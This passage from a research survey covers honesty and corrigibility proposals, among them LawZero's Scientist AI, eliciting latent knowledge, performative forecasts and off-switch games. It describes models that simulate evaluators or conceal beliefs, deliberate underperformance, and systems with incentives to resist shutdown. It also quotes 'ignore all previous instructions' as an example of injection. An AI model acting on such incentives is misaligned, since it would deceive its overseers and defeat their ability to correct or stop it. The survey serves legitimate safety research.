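The requirement applies to the training process rather than to each Predictor it produces, because an imperfect Predictor will make some asymmetrical errors by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical version is hard to certify from a model's behaviour, and they leave open exactly how it relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

In *lorxus's shortform*, lorxus doubted that the 2025 proposal would work, partly because the system would make predictions as though its words had no effect. In the 2026 design, the system instead predicts what would happen if it gave a particular answer. This is a better question, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering it accurately is an open problem.

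### The safety bound

Without a reward for steering events, training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The limit applies to the whole period of use and not to a single answer. Their main theorem is

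P(dangerous Predictor at training step t) ≤ C × R

The definitions of R and C group Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share at any loss level.

Suppose that at most one in a million untrained Predictors is dangerous at each loss level (R = 0.000001), and that training can multiply this share by at most 1,000 (C = 1,000). Then at most 0.1% of the trained Predictors at each level are dangerous. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average across levels, so it is also at most 0.1%, however training moves Predictors between levels. If C were a million, the bound would be 100% and would give no assurance.

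The theorem therefore depends on R and C being small, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. The Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users, or 10,000 in total, to let the chatbot gradually harm them all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

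The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues present the number only as an illustration. Many errors may share a cause. If 1% of Predictors had failed to learn that gradual flattery can harm people, that one gap could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of dangerous Predictors would be 1%.

Barely trained Predictors could also be a problem because the guardrail compares the risk of releasing a message with the risk of withholding it. A Predictor that has learned nothing about the effects of messages might give the same estimate for both, and every message would pass. R is the share of dangerous Predictors at the worst loss level, so it could be large even if they were rare among well-trained Predictors. A second version of the theorem avoids this problem by treating each loss level separately. It gives more assurance if training ends at levels where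 dangerous Predictors are rare.

C may be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that directly favours dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if the features that reduce the loss also tended to occur in dangerous Predictors. Removing the direct signal therefore makes a large C less likely but does not provide a numerical estimate of C.

Researchers could test these claims by searching for dangerous Predictors among models with similar losses. Finding many would show that the assumed R was too small, but finding none would be weaker evidence, because dangerous Predictors might be rare in the sample or hard to recognize.

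### What the bound does not cover

A Predictor that matched the ideal posterior exactly would still need an adequate guardrail. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so it can miss small risks that add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases added together, a 0.1% chance of harm would become about 13%, even though every answer had passed a threshold of 0.5. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guardrail keeps total risk within the limit when the Predictor's answers are ideal. With that assumption and unlimited computing power, the system would end up safe even without the bound. The bound is meant to cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces along the way.

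The theorem also defines danger in terms of the ideal posterior rather than actual outcomes. If the training data contain too little evidence of some hazard, the ideal posterior may miss it. A Predictor could then match the posterior perfectly, count as safe under the theorem and still contribute to a disaster. The data and the prior must also be neutral, because someone who could manipulate them might make the posterior itself lead to harm.

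Several other harms are outside the scope of the theorem:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power and do not form a coordinated pattern
- misuse by people who ask an honest Predictor for help with something harmful
- prompts designed to make the Predictor fail
- agents built on top of the Predictor
- interactions between several Predictors

Source-marking might give some protection against hidden instructions in prompts. If a document includes "ignore all previous instructions", the system would record only that someone wrote those words, and it has no training to follow them. LawZero expects this to make many familiar attacks less effective but notes that the question needs more study. An attacker could also target the contextualization stage, for example by getting a false claim recorded as a measurement.

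### Whether truth estimates extend beyond checkable facts

In politics, history or psychology, nearly all the training data would be communication acts. The Predictor might then learn to treat "X is true" as if it meant "experts would agree with X", since both could explain what experts write. Bengio and colleagues reply that a claim's truth has to help explain many different records, including measurements, translations, contradictions and statements by people with different motives. A wrong interpretation might fit some of them but should fit them all together less well than the correct one.

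This reply is more convincing for blood pressure than for intentions, because a claim about blood pressure has more connections to measurements. Bengio and colleagues treat the reply as an assumption to test. For example, researchers could check whether the Predictor gives different answers to "X is true" and "A claims X" when it should, and the same answer when they reword or translate X. Bengio and colleagues don't guarantee that the Predictor would find moral truths, if there are any.

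Research on ordinary language models provides some indirect support. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a small model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts, then developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict the text that followed. Similar patterns in pretrained language models supported this explanation. Predicting text can therefore produce a representation of truth without source marks. But the experiment depended on facts that the model could memorize, so it does not show that the signal would be reliable on disputed questions.

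Other researchers have trained models on text marked with its source, though not for LawZero's purpose. In *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached random tags to statements, using one tag for statements that helped answer related questions. In later training, the models made more use of new statements with that tag. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) placed each document's web address before its text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 33% less data to match the performance of standard pretraining.

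These results suggest that models can learn from source marks, and that adding them need not make pretraining less efficient. Neither experiment tested whether marks lead to calibrated estimates of truth. The result with tags also suggests a risk that a model that learns to rely on a source may treat its false claims as true. In the tea example, the Predictor has the harder task of inferring why Reed would make the claim if it were false.

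### Hidden goals and approximate answers

Even with no reward for consequences, training might produce an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to either appear in the Explainer's hidden statements or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which training penalizes and which should be rare. The second part of this reply depends on the same assumption as the bound. One inner optimizer could be the common cause of thousands of errors, so the number of errors alone does not show that such an optimizer is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues accept that some beliefs inside the network might never appear in words, which would undermine the first part of the reply.

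Another objection is that nobody can calculate the ideal posterior, or directly check how far the Predictor is from it. The proposed remedy is to leave a margin for error. If the Predictor's probabilities are within three percentage points of the posterior, an estimate below 7% implies that the posterior is below 10%. But this requires a reliable limit on the error, and the 2026 paper leaves measuring this uncertainty to future work.

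Bengio and colleagues prove that a certain kind of overconfidence becomes rare with enough training. For example, the share of questions on which the Predictor gives a probability above 95% but the ideal posterior is below 90% approaches zero. The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it is given in use, so it adds little evidence that this will happen. The proof also allows large errors on rare questions, which matter if a person or another AI system is searching for them.

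### Agents built on the Predictor

A simple program could turn an honest Predictor into an agent by listing possible actions, asking the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carrying out the one most likely to succeed. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin mentioned this as a past criticism of the plan, and Bengio replied that building such agents is now part of the plan. LawZero intends to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and later as the basis for agents with similar safety guarantees.

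An agent that searches for actions with high scores may also find the Predictor's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in every 10,000 harmful actions, an agent that tries 100,000 of them will find about ten that pass. Bengio proposes that the Predictor also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject questions on which it is unsure. This would help with mistakes the Predictor is unsure about, but not with those it makes confidently.

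The 2026 theorem covers only the Predictor, not these agents, although Bengio told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for them. Accurate predictions also do not ensure that such an agent would let people correct it or switch it off, because accuracy does not determine which goals the agent is given.

### Whether the approach can compete

A safe system will have little effect if developers can't afford it or prefer more capable ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that source-marking adds information to ordinary training data and removes none, so a Predictor could learn as much as a language model of the same size. In principle, asking the Predictor how likely a text is to continue with each possible word would even recover next-word predictions. They describe this parity as an engineering requirement that nobody has yet tested.

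The approach also requires marking an enormous body of text, and errors in the marking could label claims as facts. Averaging over the Explainer's suggestions takes more computation than answering directly. The design also calls for training the Predictor from scratch, because ordinary pretraining does not keep claims and facts apart. Fine-tuning an existing model on marked text would be a first experiment that takes less computation, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could provide evidence about the benefits.

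Competing systems also learn by acting and receiving rewards for the results. The Predictor can't learn this way without giving up consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can run searches and programs and use other tools, then pass the results to the Predictor as evidence. This would give the system up-to-date information, but it might not replace the skills that other models gain from practice. The disadvantage should matter less for a guardrail, which only has to judge actions that another system proposes.

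LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic donors. In July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used as a guardrail for other AI systems.

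## Whether rewarding accurate probabilities produces honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. Using such a rule to train honesty, which means saying what one believes, assumes that trainers can see which answers were right and that stating a probability does not change the outcome. If trainers can't check the answers, a model can learn to predict their judgment instead of the truth. If a forecast affects what happens, a false forecast can score better than a true one.

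### Questions that trainers cannot check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. People watching the video would not notice the tampering, but the system must represent it somewhere in its internal calculations to predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the system to report such facts.

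The obvious method is to add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train it on simple cases in which people know the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator translates the system's internal information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers as long as people judge correctly, but when tampering is good enough to fool people, only the direct translator reports it. If the training labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator even has the lower loss, because it reproduces them.

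Asking for probabilities does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose a model gives a program a 20% chance of being correct but a 90% chance of being approved by an engineer. If trainers treat the engineer's verdict as the outcome, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.58 for stating 20% and 0.09 for stating 90%. The model that states 90% is perfectly calibrated, but only with respect to the engineer's verdicts. On programs that the engineer always judges correctly, the two probabilities are the same, so good calibration on those programs does not show which probability the model has learned to state.

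*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's contest for solutions to the problem, describes one attempt to separate the two reporters. The attempt uses pairs of situations with the same video, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any hidden difference between the two situations, not just whether the diamond is there.

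### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. In its main example, an AI weather reporter reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The trainers have the same measurements but no record of sunshine, so they can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine. The paper represents this with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which quantities affect which others, what the system observes and what its reward depends on. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the reporter can often infer it, but the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

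In this framework, an answer is honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. Correct feedback encourages honesty where trainers can provide it. The paper compares this to a football referee who is rewarded for every call that a video review confirms. The referee does best by always making the call that seems most likely to be right, even though some will be wrong. The difficulty is what the system will do where the trainers' feedback would be wrong.

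The theorem assumes an evaluator who makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make one in some other situation. It also assumes a training method that does not distinguish between systems that perform perfectly in training. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. Under these assumptions, a strategy that relies only on the system's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback.

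The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator's verdict. Since the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals there. A system that understands the world correctly and always aims to match the verdict therefore does perfectly in training. An indifferent method may select it, because it behaves as well there as an honest system. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this system gives the wrong answer although it considers another answer more likely.

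For example, suppose the trainers assume that dry days are sunny, and that this was true of every day in the training data. On a dry but overcast day, an honest reporter that infers the cloud from the temperature would answer "cloudy". An evaluation simulator would make the same inference but answer "sunny", because the trainers would.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every system that does perfectly by the evaluator's standard is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less damage, because the most likely answer can still be the best one to give, but they would distort a stated probability. If one verdict in ten is wrong at random, an answer with a 99% chance of being right has a 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 89% chance of approval, so a calibration reward would train the model to state 89%.

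### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that training cannot guarantee an honest system, but it does not give the probability of a dishonest one. The theorem would still hold if 99 of every 100 training runs produced an honest system.

Which reporter training finds depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Real training methods are unlikely to be exactly neutral between honest reporting and simulating the evaluator. An evaluation simulator has to model the evaluator as well as the world, which could make honest reporting the simpler solution. But language models learn from human text, so they already have a lot of practice predicting what people would conclude. Christiano and colleagues considered it unclear which reporter training would find. The theorem does not settle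 the question, but it shows that good answers in training are not enough to guarantee honesty.

The theorem also does not rule out training that uses a system's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which analyse that activity, as a source of feedback. Probes trained on internal activity have already recovered information about a model's errors that its stated confidence left out. But developers usually train probes on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, a competent person's judgment matches the truth, so a probe might detect the model's prediction of human judgment instead. Internal access gives developers more information, but they would still have to show that a probe tracks the truth rather than that prediction.

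Friedl and colleagues also explain why proper scoring rules do not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest if the forecaster already wants a high score, but ELK requires training a system to stay honest in use, when nobody scores its answers. Although the paper's formal results concern single answers such as "sunny", the proof idea also applies to probabilities, because throughout perfect training the chance that an answer is true equals the chance that the evaluator will approve it.

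The theorem makes the problem look easier than it is by assuming that the system and its trainers describe the world using the same quantities, so that a question about sunshine has one clear meaning for both. An advanced system might represent the world in ways that don't correspond to human concepts, which would make it harder even to define an honest answer.

### LawZero's reply

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as LawZero's Scientist AI, so a lack of goals is not enough to avoid the problem. LawZero's reply depends instead on how it would train its Predictor, the part of the Scientist AI that estimates whether statements are true.

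In the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, no evaluator grades the Predictor's answers to unresolved questions. The Predictor also has separate statements for "the diamond is in the vault" and "a guard would say that the diamond is in the vault". A human simulator in effect answers the second question when asked the first, and LawZero expects the training records to keep the two separate. The Explainer, which proposes hidden causes, must also state its reasoning in words. If its steps do not support the conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, and training penalizes that inconsistency.

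The training target is also unique because only the ideal posterior has zero loss, so an honest Predictor and an evaluation simulator could not both reach the minimum. But real training would stop short of the minimum, and Predictors with similar losses could still differ on questions that nobody can check. The argument also depends on the untested assumption that the Predictor gives "the diamond is in the vault" its ordinary meaning.

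Bengio and colleagues concede that the ELK problem is "not fully resolved", so the network could hold beliefs that it never reports. Their formal standard of accuracy allows this because they define honesty as giving answers close to the ideal posterior without any strategic purpose, whether or not those answers match the network's internal beliefs. A Predictor could closely meet that standard and still be dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. LawZero replies that its safety argument does not require a full solution, but that argument depends on coordinated errors being rare.

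### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even when everyone can see the outcome, a proper score can reward a false report. Suppose a model publishes the probability c that a town's petrol stations will run out of fuel, and drivers who see a high forecast fill their tanks early. The actual probability of a shortage is then

p = 0.2 + 0.6c

Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the chance of the event 0.2 + 0.6p. If the model announces 30%, the chance becomes 38%, so the announcement makes the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of 50% remains correct, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a fixed point and use it as their standard of honesty.

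If a model assigns probability c to an event whose true probability is p, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the squared error of the forecast, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Announced probability | Actual probability | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
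| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the worst score. Announcing 0% or 100% is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score by more than the error worsens it. Both extremes also get the same score, although a shortage is four times as likely after an announcement of 100% as after one of 0%. The log score rules out these extremes, but the best announcement under it is still false. It is either about 17%, when the actual chance is then 30%, or about 83%, when the actual chance is then 70%.

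A score is strictly proper if only the true probability scores best on average when forecasts don't influence outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper score guarantees honesty when forecasts do influence outcomes. For each such score, forecasts can influence outcomes in a way that leaves exactly one honest forecast but gives another forecast a better score. If the influence is smooth and chosen at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it is exactly 0% or 100%.

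The possible error depends on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. For yes-or-no events under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by at most half the strength of that influence. In the petrol example, the strength is 0.6, so the limit is 30 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. The researchers also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the actual probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

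Some situations have several honest forecasts. In the paper's example, an AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if a newspaper published it. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Rewarding low scores therefore favors 10% and 90% equally over 60%, even though publishing 10% makes a run unlikely and publishing 90% makes it very likely.

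This incentive arises only if training rewards a model for the outcomes of forecasts that people have seen, so it doesn't affect calibration rewards on mathematics problems or past events.

### Changing the score or the procedure

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a different proper score can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, provided that forecasts have limited influence on the event. Their score makes the penalty for errors grow exponentially with the probability. In the petrol example, such a score could make 52.5% the best announcement, after which the actual chance would be 51.5%. But a small error near 67% would then count about 22,000 times as much as the same error near 50%, so the score would do little to train a model to give accurate probabilities around 50%. The paper proves that any score with a similar guarantee must have this kind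 of imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that avoids it in a setting that includes audits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) instead applies proper scores to conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under a stated condition. In the petrol example, the model could give the probability of a shortage under each possible announcement, and someone else could choose which announcement to publish.

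Another solution changes how the model learns from outcomes. It comes from research on performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the data they are meant to predict. A performatively optimal prediction has the best score once its own effects are counted, while a performatively stable one has the best score if those effects are held fixed. In the petrol example, 0% and 100% are optimal under the Brier score, but only 50% is stable.

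Repeated retraining can reach the stable forecast. Suppose the first announced forecast is 100%, and shortages follow 80% of the time. The developers train the next version to match that frequency, so its forecast is 80%, and the frequency falls to 68%. The next version's forecast is 68%, and the frequency falls to about 61%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to the stable forecast of 50%. Training never rewards the model for changing the outcome, because the developers treat each observed frequency as fixed while they train the next version.

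When there are several stable forecasts, the starting point determines which one this process reaches. In the bank example, a forecast that starts below 60% drifts towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts towards 90%. Both end points are honest, and neither the model nor the score selects one because of its effects, even though the difference would matter a great deal to the bank's customers.

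Some earlier proposals avoid the problem by asking the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Suppose the chance of a shortage is 30% without an announcement. Training a model to predict this case gives it no incentive to manipulate drivers, so it will report 30%. If the town then publishes the forecast, the chance rises to 38%. The model answered the question honestly, but its forecast misleads readers who think it describes their own situation.

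### LawZero's treatment of predictions as interventions

The Scientist AI design separates predicting the effects of an announcement from deciding what to announce. Bengio and colleagues treat each released prediction as an intervention, an action that sets what the system announces. In the petrol example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of a shortage for each figure the system might announce, such as 20% or 50%. Because the effects of its announcements never influence its training, the Predictor could not get a better score by making shortages more predictable.

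The program around the Predictor then looks for an announcement that matches the Predictor's estimate of what would follow it, here 50%. If several match, the program chooses between them by written rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest estimated risk of harm. In the bank example, it could choose 10%. The system would still influence whether the bank run happens, but people could inspect and change the rule behind that influence.

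The result depends on how well the Predictor estimates the effects of its own announcements. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up simple situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Even small errors can matter when the influence is strong. Suppose the true chance of a shortage is 0.05 + 0.9c, where c is the announced probability, so the only honest forecast is 50%. If the Predictor estimates the chance as 0.05 + 0.8c, it would announce 25%, and the actual chance would be 27.5%. The forecast would be nearly accurate, even though a small error had almost halved the chance of a shortage. An equally small error could raise the risk in another case, so accurate public forecasts do not show that a system has little effect on events.

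Sometimes no self-consistent forecast exists. Suppose the town orders extra fuel whenever the forecast is at least 50%, which cuts the chance of a shortage from 70% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the program could announce the forecast with the smallest error, which is just under 50%. But that would leave the town without extra fuel and with a 70% chance of a shortage. The design's guardrail might not block it, because the risk would be no higher than if the system had given no answer.

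### Lying, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance

Theory does not settle whether calibration training makes models more honest in practice, and no published experiment seems to directly test its effect on lying, sycophancy or deliberate underperformance. Sahoo tested the reverse, whether training a model to agree with users harms its calibration, and found no statistically significant change. Even after recalibration, the sycophantic model's errors had a different pattern from those of a version fine-tuned on correct answers. This may be a sign of subtler damage, but it does not show how calibration training would affect sycophancy.

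A calibration reward penalizes confident false answers that a program can check, so it should discourage lies on those questions. It does not reward honesty on questions whose answers nobody can check, and it may not help a model resist users who push for a particular answer.

Calibration protects even less against deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides an ability, for example to pass a test meant to detect dangerous skills. Under some calibration rewards, models learned to give empty answers with 0% confidence. This was not necessarily deception, but it shows that a model can be very well calibrated while performing far below its ability.

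Researchers could test directly whether a calibration reward produces honesty by training one copy of a model with that reward and another with a correctness reward. They would then give both copies a reason to mislead, such as a user who wants agreement or a prompt stating that a high score will lead developers to remove an ability. They could compare each copy's answers with the ones it gives to the same questions in a neutral conversation, as a rough measure of what it believes. Some questions should cover subjects that the researchers can check but that training never graded, because honesty on graded subjects might not carry over to others.

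## Whether uncertainty makes a system accept correction

Even if a system reported its probabilities honestly, people would still need to be able to stop it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Some researchers argue that uncertainty gives a system a reason to allow this. If its goal is to do what people want but it is unsure what that is, it can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

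### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this argument as a game between a robot and a person. The robot can take an action without asking, propose it and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what the action is worth to them.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting without asking earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Deferring to a person who judges perfectly earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

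Real people make mistakes. If the action is good with probability p and the person decides wrongly with probability e, the expected values are

deferring: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Deferring to the person is better than acting only if p, the robot's probability that the action is right, is below 1 − e, the probability that the person judges the action correctly. The same rule applies to referring a case to an expert when the referral carries no penalty.

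| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Acting | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 99% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 99% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The person is equally reliable in the second and fourth rows, but the robot has learned enough that it no longer has a reason to defer. A larger penalty for bad actions can make deferring worthwhile for longer. If a bad action is worth −100 instead of −1, then at 99% confidence acting earns −0.01 on average and deferring earns 0.89. The robot would have to be about 99.95% sure that an action was good before acting without asking was better.

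In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened a robot's incentive to defer, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. They conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective, so designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible. Calibration therefore matters to their argument, but the robot needs it in its estimates of what people want.

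*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the game to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that a robot that knows things the person doesn't may do better to avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a robot might know that an alarming reading comes from a broken sensor, while a person who sees only the reading would sensibly stop the robot. Letting the two communicate through a limited channel can make the robot defer less.

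### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision about the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might prefer to learn from those before accepting shutdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this problem fully updated deference.

MIRI's essay *updated deference* describes a system with three equally likely theories of what people want. Pursuing the right theory is worth 1, pursuing a wrong one is worth 0, and people would achieve 0.5 without the system. Acting on a guess is worth 1/3 on average, which is less than 0.5, so the system should accept shutdown. But if it could find out which theory is right by observing people, and this reduced the value by 0.1, staying on would be worth 0.9. A system that foresees this has a reason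 to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. The system has a reason to defer only if people's behaviour reflects what they want, and in that case it can also learn from their behaviour. If some uncertainty remained after it had seen all the evidence, it would average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had a fixed goal.

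Losing the reason to defer does no harm if the system has learned the right goal. If a calibrated system is 99% sure and a person errs 5% of the time, overruling the person would improve the average outcome by 0.04. The danger is that a system might become confident in the wrong goal.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error could make an uncertain system ignore correction. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In the example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and an alternative is always worth 1. The person knows which value is correct and can advise the system. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system read −50 as +54. The faulty system is still uncertain which value is correct, but both values it considers exceed 1, so no advice can change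 its choice. It also has no reason to obey an instruction to shut down.

In 5% of cases, the system is faulty and the value is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if the system made the best choice in every other case, the average would be about −1.05. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can recommend the alternative and shut the system down if it does something else, which raises the average to 0.9.

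Hard-coding a shutdown command works only if the system has no reason to avoid situations where people can use it. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because it would lead even a correctly programmed system to shut down. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the system has no incentive to remove.

### Russell's reply and other approaches

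Stuart Russell, a co-author of the original off-switch paper, debated the problem with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that a system should start with a weak prior that covers many possible human values, then act cautiously and ask permission while it learns. He said it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every better goal a probability of zero. He added that even if the prior excluded people's true values, a system that learned nearly the right ones might give people 99.9% of the achievable benefit, probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

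Yudkowsky replied that a system stops looking for evidence when finding more is no longer worth the effort, which can happen before it is certain. He also predicted that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten identifies the main disagreement as whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

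Carey's example shows that this is possible, but not how likely it is. Russell's 99.9% figure depends on the assumption that a small error in the learned values leads to a small loss. That may not be true of a system that pursues those values very effectively. Yudkowsky's prediction about learning rules is also unproven.

Researchers still disagree about how much to rely on uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends the approach but treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead makes corrigibility a separate safety target, so it does not have to follow from uncertainty about values. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a system learns from rewards when to act and when to ask.

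### Facts, reliability and values

An AI assistant asked to free up space on a shared drive might consider deleting a folder of old photographs. It may be unsure about a fact (whether another copy exists), its own reliability (how often its judgments about copies are right), and the owner's values (whether the owner would mind losing the folder). The off-switch argument works best when the person knows something that the system does not. That is likely to be true of the owner's wishes, but the assistant can check for another copy itself.

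Calibration training mostly addresses facts and reliability, because developers can score a model's confidence against answer keys and real outcomes. Qiu and colleagues trained models to infer simulated users' tastes in flights, but they had defined those tastes themselves, so they had an answer key. There is none for what people would want in a situation they have never faced, which raises the same problem as honesty on other questions nobody can check. A model can therefore be well calibrated on exams and forecasts but overconfident about what its user wants.

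A system may need to ask before acting even when it knows what someone wants. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats permission as a separate reason to ask, even when the system knows every relevant fact. The owner of the photographs might be happy to delete them but still expect the assistant to check first.

Better probability estimates also make a system equally better at planning for helpful and harmful goals. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of success and plan B has a 50% chance. An agent that wrongly gives A a 40% chance will choose B and succeed half the time, while a calibrated agent will choose A and succeed 80% of the time.

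Better forecasts can weaken a system's reason to defer. Suppose a system has the wrong goal and is 99% sure that an action serves it. If it expects the person to decide against this goal only 0.5% of the time, deferring is worth 0.985 to the system, compared with 0.98 for acting. If it correctly forecasts that the person will decide against the goal 90% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.09. LawZero's consequence-invariant training does not rule out this effect in agents built on its Predictor.

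### Whether unsure models ask first

Today's language models may not work like the robot in the game, so researchers have to test whether uncertainty makes these models defer. Kumaran and colleagues showed that a model's confidence affects whether it abstains, but they tested only factual questions, which concern the model's reliability and not what people want.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models the choice of answering a question or passing it to an expert. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking. All seven models asked more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, the share of questions they passed to the expert ranged across models from 38% to 98% for the tenth they were least sure about, and from 0% to 52% for the tenth they were most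 sure about.

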